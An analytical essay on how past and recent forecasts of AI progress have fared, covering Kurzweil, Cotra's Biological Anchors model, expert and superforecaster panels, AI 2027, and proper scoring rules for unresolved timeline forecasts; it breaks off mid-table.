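Kurzweil's lists of predictions have been graded the most thoroughly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil said he began studying technological change because businesses so often fail by getting their timing wrong, so it seems fair to hold him to his dates. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers.

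| Volunteers' verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Armstrong and his co-authors thought it impressive that 42% of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were true or weakly true, since many were quite specific. The figure depends a lot on how the predictions are graded. A stricter grader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil at 10 to 20%, while reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that he learned little from feedback, and that people should trust his model of exponential trends more than his judgement. The later hardware figures count against the model too, because he relied on growth that kept accelerating.

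The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements in the 2019 list, and they judged all five false. These statements were about virtual reality, such as three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Some readers wondered whether Kurzweil was ten years early, or whether everything took twice as long as he expected. The first correction would move his Turing-test date from 2029 to 2039, and the second would move it to 2059. But models passed the ordinary form of the test in 2025, so his record on virtual reality would have been a poor guide to how soon machines could hold a conversation.

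## Compute models and expert panels tested since 2020

Moravec and Simon forecast different events decades apart, which makes it hard to say who did better. Forecasts made since 2020 come closer to a direct test of the two methods. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a hardware-based forecast much more detailed than any of Moravec's. In 2022 a large panel forecast several of the quantities she had used, and some of their values are now known.

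### How Biological Anchors works

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, or Bio Anchors, forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Machines might do this by working alongside people, so she considered TAI easier to achieve than HLMI in the strict sense. She asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model, which takes far more computing than running a machine as fast as a brain, the milestone Moravec had tried to date.

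Cotra started with the number of FLOP needed to train such a model using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so she took six guesses from biology. The lifetime guess was the computing one brain does as a person grows up, and the evolution guess was all the computing that animal brains have ever done. Another used the amount of information in the human genome. The remaining three assumed a model about as powerful as a brain, but differed in whether it had to learn from tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Longer tasks raise the requirement because the model does more computing before it gets feedback. She weighted the six guesses and combined them into one probability distribution.

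Three trends then determine when someone can meet the requirement, and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets them out. Cotra expected the computing that a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years after 2025. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, with a later ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. And she expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years. The training becomes affordable in the first year when:

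spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithms ≥ requirement

Because the compute requirement is a distribution, the forecast is a probability for each year. Epoch AI gives this as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra's own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

Cotra's model estimated when training the AI would become affordable, which could differ from when the AI would exist. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, because companies would also need data and testing, and too low for late in the century, because by then researchers would probably have found another way to build it. For dates 10 to 50 years ahead, she used the probabilities unchanged, without adding a delay for software.

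### Why the date came out so late

In 2023, Tom Davidson added AI's own contribution to AI research to the Bio Anchors model, which moved its median forecast from 2053 to 2043. John Crox graded Davidson's version in a 2025 report card, comparing its assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The writer Scott Alexander drew on that report card in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) and concluded that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

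The quantity that matters is effective compute, or training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8 times (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and prices, so they roughly predicted the enormous data centres of the past few years. They did not account for companies running each training job for longer. About three-quarters of the shortfall in their forecasts, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from underestimating algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the 30% they expected.

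Alexander puts the gap at roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in 22 years, in 2042, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 12, in 2032. Davidson's full model gave 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch's numbers.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, a model from 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't tune a program directly for a goal nobody has reached, as they can for a narrow test.

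Her caution explains less than a third of the error, because a 16-month halving time still means growth of only 68% a year, far below 200%. The larger problem was that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the possible savings already made. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

A blogger called Nostalgebraist had pointed out that a model with many parts could still depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for the trends in prices and algorithms instead of distributions. This made the final range too narrow, and the model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates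 as early as today's typical forecast.

The corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect, but no one yet knows whether it is accurate. If human-level AI arrives in 2060, Cotra's original median will have been off by ten years and the corrected date by thirty.

### The dispute over the requirement

Some critics replied to Alexander that he had blamed the wrong number. They thought the hard part was estimating how much computing human-level AI needs, and that Cotra had no sound way to do it. Averaging several guesses helps only if each guess has some connection with the truth. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If one of them is wrong by a factor of a billion, estimating the other four carefully won't make the product accurate. The critics singled out the evolution guess,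 more than 90% of which is computing by nematode worms.

Alexander had argued that the odd guesses had little effect on the forecast because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. A model that keeps only the most plausible guess, a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, gives almost the same date. The average was therefore close to Cotra's best single guess, but the critics doubt that guess too.

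The growth figures allow a rough test of the estimated compute requirement. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, so a requirement twelve orders of magnitude higher is about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year and human-level AI arrives in a given year, the error in the estimate is the gap between 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP and the effective compute available that year.

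| Arrival | Effective compute available, in 2020 terms | Error in a requirement of 3 × 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Too high by a factor of nearly a million |
| 2030 | About 6 × 10³³ FLOP | Too high by a factor of about 50 |

If human-level AI has already arrived, the critics are right. If it arrives around 2030, the compute requirement was a good guess by the standards of this subject, and Alexander is right that algorithms caused most of the error. If it takes until 2060, the requirement was probably too low, or the methods of the 2020s could not meet it at any affordable scale.

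The critics also pointed to models that do extra computing while answering, an approach that became important in 2024. Cotra's calculation covers only training, so it leaves out this gain. Alexander accepts that the gain sped up progress but thinks it is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. One participant in the discussion similarly defended Cotra, arguing that the extra computing soon costs more than hiring a person.

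### What the 2022 panel said

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the best source for what careful people forecast in 2022 without using a model. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October that year with 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other large-scale risks. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and could win prizes for good explanations.

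For the main timing question, the organisers described an "advanced AI" as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to catch it out, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median was 2046 both for the experts as a whole and for the nine AI specialists among them.

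Cotra's original 2050 lies between the two groups, so the headline dates are weak evidence of which method was better. The panel's answers also varied widely with the question. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or have a comparable effect. The organisers defined TAI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in one year, and the superforecasters gave it only a 3.75% chance by 2070. Some answers contradicted each other. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 at least as likely as not, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, by 2072.

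### The same quantities, forecast both ways

The panel's forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithms allow a closer comparison with Cotra.

| Quantity | Cotra | Superforecasters | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (as revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | Already higher than both in 2023 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | Too early to judge |
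| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | Between the two |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years from 2024 | About 9 months recently |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (image classification only) | About 8 to 9 months |

Cotra was closer on price, mostly because she and the panel answered different questions. The panel forecast the retail price of a chip, while she allowed for the discounts that large companies get. She also had to raise her estimate in 2022 because newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large buyers paid two to three times less, and companies used about half of each chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these changes amount to a factor of 6 to 14, so her original price forecast was roughly ten times too pessimistic,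 although the trend was about right.

Spending is a better test. Hadshar reports that by 2023 the most expensive training run had cost more than the $35 million the panel forecast for 2024, but less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra forecast for 2025. If spending then grew 2.5 times a year, the rate given by 80,000 Hours, the most expensive run cost between $90 million and $250 million in 2024 and between $220 million and $625 million in 2025. The panel's forecast would then be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 7, and Cotra's too high by a factor of 1.6 to 5. Her error was somewhat smaller, even though she was forecasting five years ahead and the panel only two.

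The two sides had reasoned differently about money. Many panellists multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. They argued that training had cost about $10 million for years, that big companies were cutting costs, and that the growth could not last. Cotra asked how much a company with $50 billion to $100 billion in cash would pay if it thought it could build a transformative model. Moravec's forecast had been badly wrong because he assumed a budget of only $1,000, and in 2022 most of the panel also assumed too small a budget, though their error was less severe.

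The panel forecast algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra, although all the forecasts were too slow. The comparison is loose because the panel forecast progress on image tasks up to 2030, while Cotra forecast progress towards transformative AI up to 2100.

Hadshar also put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, keeping her estimate of the compute required. The chance that someone could afford the training by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median moved to around 2090 (2080 in the companion article). The slow growth in spending made the most difference, as it did when *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* repeated the exercise with a compute model from Epoch AI. The superforecasters' inputs implied a 35% chance of affordable training by 2070, about nine times the 3.75% they gave when asked directly about TAI. The stricter definition of TAI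 in the direct question explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that they had not derived their dates from these inputs, so correcting their view of spending might not have changed their dates for TAI.

### How the panel did on questions that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

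| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts were also more optimistic about green technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Some of the experts' success with AI may therefore come from a habit of expecting new technology to do well.

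Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than individuals but did not beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, for which such rules work well.

In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in compute, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. This is roughly what one would see if they, like Cotra, had underestimated how fast algorithms were improving.

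### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
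| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts look good except on hacking and revenue, but news that came out while the survey was open helped some respondents. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents forecast much higher scores.

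People who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly higher than people who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can expect quick progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. A year of benchmark results cannot settle that disagreement. Cotra, whose compute model had misjudged how fast algorithms would improve, came third out of the 421 participants.

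*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, made much bolder forecasts, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work by estimating, for each numerical forecast, how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. The combined score was about 0.65. At that pace, the scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

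The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had the best SWE-bench score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, only a fifth of the expected gain. The length of coding tasks AI could finish was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the authors' model, or 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall result from 0.65 to 0.75, though the authors thought this a worse measure.

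In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the figure at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so not all of the rise reflects faster progress. Although progress was about a quarter slower than the scenario predicted, the scenario was closer than most forecasts of the period.

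Many of the figures in Todd's comparison of forecasters come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd joined the panel as a forecaster in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
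| Length of task AI finishes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The heads of AI companies came closest in Todd's comparison, although things they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

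The choice of panel may matter more than the choice between a panel and a model. In early 2025, the AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. Months later, most of the LEAP panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Both groups used judgement and could look up the same scores. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they already followed AI closely.

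LEAP's experts also underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a report from November 2025, they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed in November.

The panel's latest forecasts of when AGI will arrive date from April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both medians are conditional on most LEAP panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which each group thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts'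 median is about 2057. The superforecasters' conditional median is three years earlier than the experts', whereas in 2022 their median was 14 years later, on a different question.

The same survey asked what length of task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

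### Forecasts from measured abilities

Many recent forecasters now measure what AI can already do, extend the trend, and choose a level that would count as human-level AI, rather than estimating how many FLOP it needs. This resembles hardware forecasting because it uses an explicit trend and a threshold. But choosing the threshold and deciding which part of the trend to trust both take judgement, so these forecasts don't belong cleanly in either group.

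METR's time horizon is the usual measure. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives its doubling time as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Going from five-hour tasks to month-long ones takes about five doublings, or nearly three years at the historical rate and less than two at the 2025 rate.

Cotra tried this method in January 2026, when the best model had a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a person five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she guessed 24 in case the recent speed-up was real. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised her guess to over 100. The measure was also becoming less precise, because METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight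 hours, and the new model could sometimes do 14 of them. The new model's 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to tell whether it was on the old trend or a faster one.

Long tasks may also be easier to divide than short ones. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up, but a team usually breaks a year-long project into pieces that each take a few weeks. If AI agents can divide work the same way, an agent that reliably handles two-week tasks might be able to complete projects of any length. A forecaster who sets the threshold at a year-long task would then predict too late a date.

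The AI Futures Project has built this approach into a model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was a faster trend, and another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, had cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

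In August they added a second method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assumed that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an Automated Coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The present uplift is uncertain. An experiment by METR found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported 4 on average. With the other inputs unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives 33 months and a value of 4 gives 13 months.

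A third method, based on company revenue, gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He took the agreement as a reason for more confidence, but the authors acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced the numbers they chose. Their final forecasts were similar only for the near future. All three gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, but the forecasts reached 90% in April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070.

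The model then appeared to fail an early test. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless someone deliberately slows development. METR's estimate was rough, though, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate unsurprising. If the true figure were at the low end of that range, the August model would need much less correction.

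## Scoring forecasts whose dates have not come

Most forecasts of AGI can be partly scored before it arrives, because the forecasters also gave probabilities for years that have already passed. Sarma and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate forecasters' track records on AGI because it has not arrived, but this is true only of the final error. In 2009 Legg gave human-level AI about a 1 in 2 chance of arriving by the end of 2026, while the AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave it about a 1 in 8 chance. If it hasn't arrived by then, Legg's forecast scores worse than theirs, by an amount that can be calculated.

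The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn the forecast into a probability distribution over arrival dates, and state any spread that the forecaster did not supply.
2. Treat each year that has passed as a yes-or-no question: did human-level AI arrive this year?
3. If it has not arrived, add up the scores for those years. The total is the log of the forecast's survival probability.
4. If it has arrived, take the log of the probability density at the arrival date.

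All logs here are natural logs. A lead of 0.7 means the leading forecaster gave twice as much probability as the other to what happened, and a lead of 2.3 means ten times as much.

### Turning a date into a distribution

A forecast of exactly 1985 gives every other year a probability of zero. The log of zero is minus infinity, so a logarithmic score would penalize the forecast as heavily for an arrival in 1986 as for one in 2060. To avoid this, the scorer has to spread some of the probability over other years.

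A log-normal distribution is a sensible choice because it treats uncertainty as a factor that multiplies or divides the waiting time. In 1959, Good gave his forecast this way, as 20 years multiplied or divided by 1.5. If that factor is one standard deviation, the spread on the log scale, written σ, is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The distributions for the single-year forecasts below all have a σ of 0.4 and the stated year as the median. A forecast of "in 20 years" then gives a 68% chance that the event happens between about 13 and 30 years later.

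The word "by" is also ambiguous in a forecast. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, maintains that a machine will pass the test by 2029, which could mean an even chance by then or near-certainty. If 2029 is his median, 57% of his probability falls after the end of 2026, but if he was 90% sure of a pass by 2029, only 13% does. The calculations below use the median, which is more favourable to him.

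### Scoring the years that have passed

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability h to arrival in a certain year, on the assumption that it has not happened earlier. If the year passes without it, the log score for that year is ln(1 − h). Adding logs is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the total over many years is:

ln(1 − h₁) + ln(1 − h₂) + … = ln S

S is the survival probability, the chance the forecaster gave that human-level AI would not have arrived by now. Legg's 2009 forecast implied a 12% chance of arrival in 2026 if it had not arrived earlier, so his penalty is 0.13 if it does not arrive that year. The 2016 survey implied a 1.7% chance, so its penalty is 0.02.

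If the answer for some year is yes, the scorer adds ln h for that year. The total is then the log of the probability the forecaster gave to that year. The density in step 4 is the equivalent of this probability at a point in time, expressed as probability per year.

The yearly questions must each cover a different year. Asking whether human-level AI arrived by 2020, then by 2021, then by 2022 counts the same uneventful years several times, which makes forecasters who predicted early arrival look worse than they were.

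A different mistake favours people who predict early arrival. "Will human-level AI arrive by 2030?" can close early only if the answer is yes, so anyone who grades only closed questions will see these people's successes first and their failures years later. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a related fault in scores that some platforms weight by participation. If a 100-day question closes on day 10, people who forecast on all ten days get credit for taking part for all 100. They can then gain by reporting a higher chance of early closure than they believe. The paper found behaviour consistent with this on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. Graders can avoid the problem by scoring every elapsed year on the same day, whatever the answer.

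### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and reports a probability q. Her expected log score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7. She expects −0.61 if she reports 70% and −0.76 if she exaggerates to 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect to gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

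Many natural-looking scoring rules fail this test. If her score were the probability she gave to the outcome, her expected score would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This rises with q, so she would do best by claiming certainty.

Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that the log score stays proper when some events have not happened yet. Doctors face this problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. For human-level AI, the possible outcomes at a cut-off date are "arrived in the first year", "arrived in the second year" and so on, plus "not yet", and the rule applies the ordinary log score to that list. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) gives the stricter result that only the true distribution, or one that observable outcomes cannot distinguish from it, has the best expected score.

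*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a general method. The scorer lumps together all the probability a forecast puts after the cut-off, just as the cut-off lumps together all later arrivals, and then applies a proper score. The drawback is that the score doesn't reflect how a forecaster divided that remaining probability, so someone who was sure of 2027 has the same score today as someone who was sure of "never".

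The proofs also assume that the cut-off date is independent of the arrival date. That assumption fails if a critic waits for a disappointing year before scoring optimistic forecasts, or if an enthusiast waits for an impressive new model.

Until human-level AI arrives, the forecast that put less probability on arrival by now always scores better. A person who said "never" loses no points each year, then scores minus infinity when it arrives. A later median doesn't quite guarantee a better score. Someone who in 2016 gave a median of 2035 with a narrow spread of 0.2 would have put less than 1% on arrival by now, compared with the survey's 12%, although the survey's median is 26 years later.

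A better score before the forecast dates arrive is therefore only weak evidence that the forecaster who predicted a later date understood AI better. Even if Legg's distribution had been exactly right, there would have been about a 50% chance that he would be trailing now.

### Legg against the 2016 survey

Counting from the start of 2010, the mean and mode of Legg's log-normal forecast (2028 and 2025) are 18 and 15 years away. In any log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode equals e raised to the power 1.5σ², so:

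σ² = ln(18 ÷ 15) ÷ 1.5 = 0.122, and σ = 0.35

The median is 18 × e^(−σ²/2), or 16.9 years, which puts it at the end of 2026. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg also gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036, which provides a check on this reconstruction. The fitted curve puts 89% of its probability in those years.

For the survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents answered in May and June 2016, so these periods end in the middle of 2025 and of 2061. The 10% point of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, which gives:

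σ = ln(45 ÷ 9) ÷ 1.28 = 1.26

The survey's spread on the log scale is thus more than three times Legg's.

| | Legg, 2009 | Survey, 2016 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability used up by the end of 2026 | 50% | 12% | |
| Survival probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | Survey 1.8 times higher |
| Log score if human-level AI has not arrived | −0.70 | −0.13 | Survey ahead by 0.57 |
| Density in the middle of 2029, per year | 5.4% | 1.5% | Legg 3.6 times higher |
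| Density in the middle of 2060, per year | 0.017% | 0.72% | Survey 43 times higher |

The survey's forecast is ahead now, but Legg's would finish well ahead if human-level AI arrived in 2029 and 3.3 times ahead if it arrived in 2030. The two probability densities cross at about the start of 2039, so Legg's forecast will finish ahead only if human-level AI arrives before then. It can now finish at most about 4.4 times ahead, but it would be 43 times behind if human-level AI arrived in 2060, and further behind if it arrived later.

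These ratios depend somewhat on the shape of the curve. Fitting a gamma curve to the same two survey points raises them from 3.6 to 4.3 and from 43 to 53. Both curves give about a 12% chance of arrival by the end of 2026. Legg made his forecast six and a half years before the survey, but this hardly affects the ratios because he gave only a 0.3% chance of arrival before the middle of 2016.

The difference between the two events matters more, because HLMI is a stricter standard than Legg's "roughly human-level" AGI and one arrival date may not suit both. According to The Decoder, Legg now expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI comes in 2028 and one scores him on full AGI in 2034, his lead over the survey falls to a factor of two. The survey's event, HLMI, could still be decades away then.

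### The same comparison with Legg's other forecast

A log-normal curve that starts in 2010, with a median of 18 years and a σ of 0.63, also fits the three dates from Legg's 2011 interview (10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050) to within a few months.

| | Legg's log-normal | Legg's interview |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability at the end of 2026 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Arrival in 2029 | Legg 3.6 times ahead of the survey | Legg 2.2 times ahead |
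| Arrival in 2060 | Survey 43 times ahead | Survey 2.2 times ahead |
| Date after which the survey wins | 2039 | 2045 |

Since the two medians are only about a year apart, most of the difference comes from how confident he sounded on each occasion. A factor of 43 is therefore mostly evidence against a narrow spread rather than against his way of forecasting. A factor of 2.2 is about the ratio between giving an event a 50% chance and giving it 23%, and one such event is too little evidence for choosing between two methods.

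A scorer therefore has to choose which version of a forecast to use before looking at the results, or else report both.

### Measuring the penalty in years

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is an alternative that measures errors in years. Let F(s) be the probability that a forecaster gave to arrival by date s. If the event happens at time t, then:

CRPS = ∫ F(s)² ds up to t, plus ∫ (1 − F(s))² ds from t onwards

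Lower scores are better. Probability placed too early or too late raises the score. If the forecast is a single year, the score is the number of years by which it missed, so there is no need to invent a spread. Taken literally, forecasts of "1985" and "1993" have accumulated bad but finite scores of 42 and 34 years by the end of 2026.

*Countdown Regression* (2018) adapted the CRPS to unresolved forecasts by penalising only probability placed before the cut-off if the event had not happened by then, and using the full formula if it had. The paper called this rule proper, but Rindt and colleagues showed that it is not. The rule penalises probability placed before the cut-off, but adds no penalty for claiming that the event will certainly have happened by the cut-off or just after. A forecaster can therefore improve her expected score by moving all her later probability to the cut-off date.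 In one of their simulations, the true distribution scored 3.9 and a false one scored 1.6, where lower is better. The log score ranked the two correctly.

Jonkers and colleagues fix this by stopping both integrals at the cut-off. With no arrival of human-level AI by the end of 2026, the penalty is then 0.62 years for Legg's log-normal forecast and 0.04 years for the survey's.

The repaired score is proper, but it responds slowly. Suppose everyone agreed that human-level AI had arrived in the middle of 2026. At the end of that December the survey would still be ahead, with a penalty of 0.42 years against Legg's 0.63, even though Legg had given that date 4.5 times as much probability. The penalty for being too late grows only as time passes after the arrival, so Legg would not overtake the survey until about May 2027.

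Jonkers and colleagues also warn against using the forecast being judged to fill in a missing date, for example by grading Legg on the error he himself would expect from now on. In their experiments, scores calculated this way sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

### Asking panels to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts before the outcome is known. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should predict their median by giving her own best guess at the truth.

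They tested a version of this on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. They told some that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, some that prizes would go to people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest that winners would be drawn at random.

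| What decided the prize | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 |

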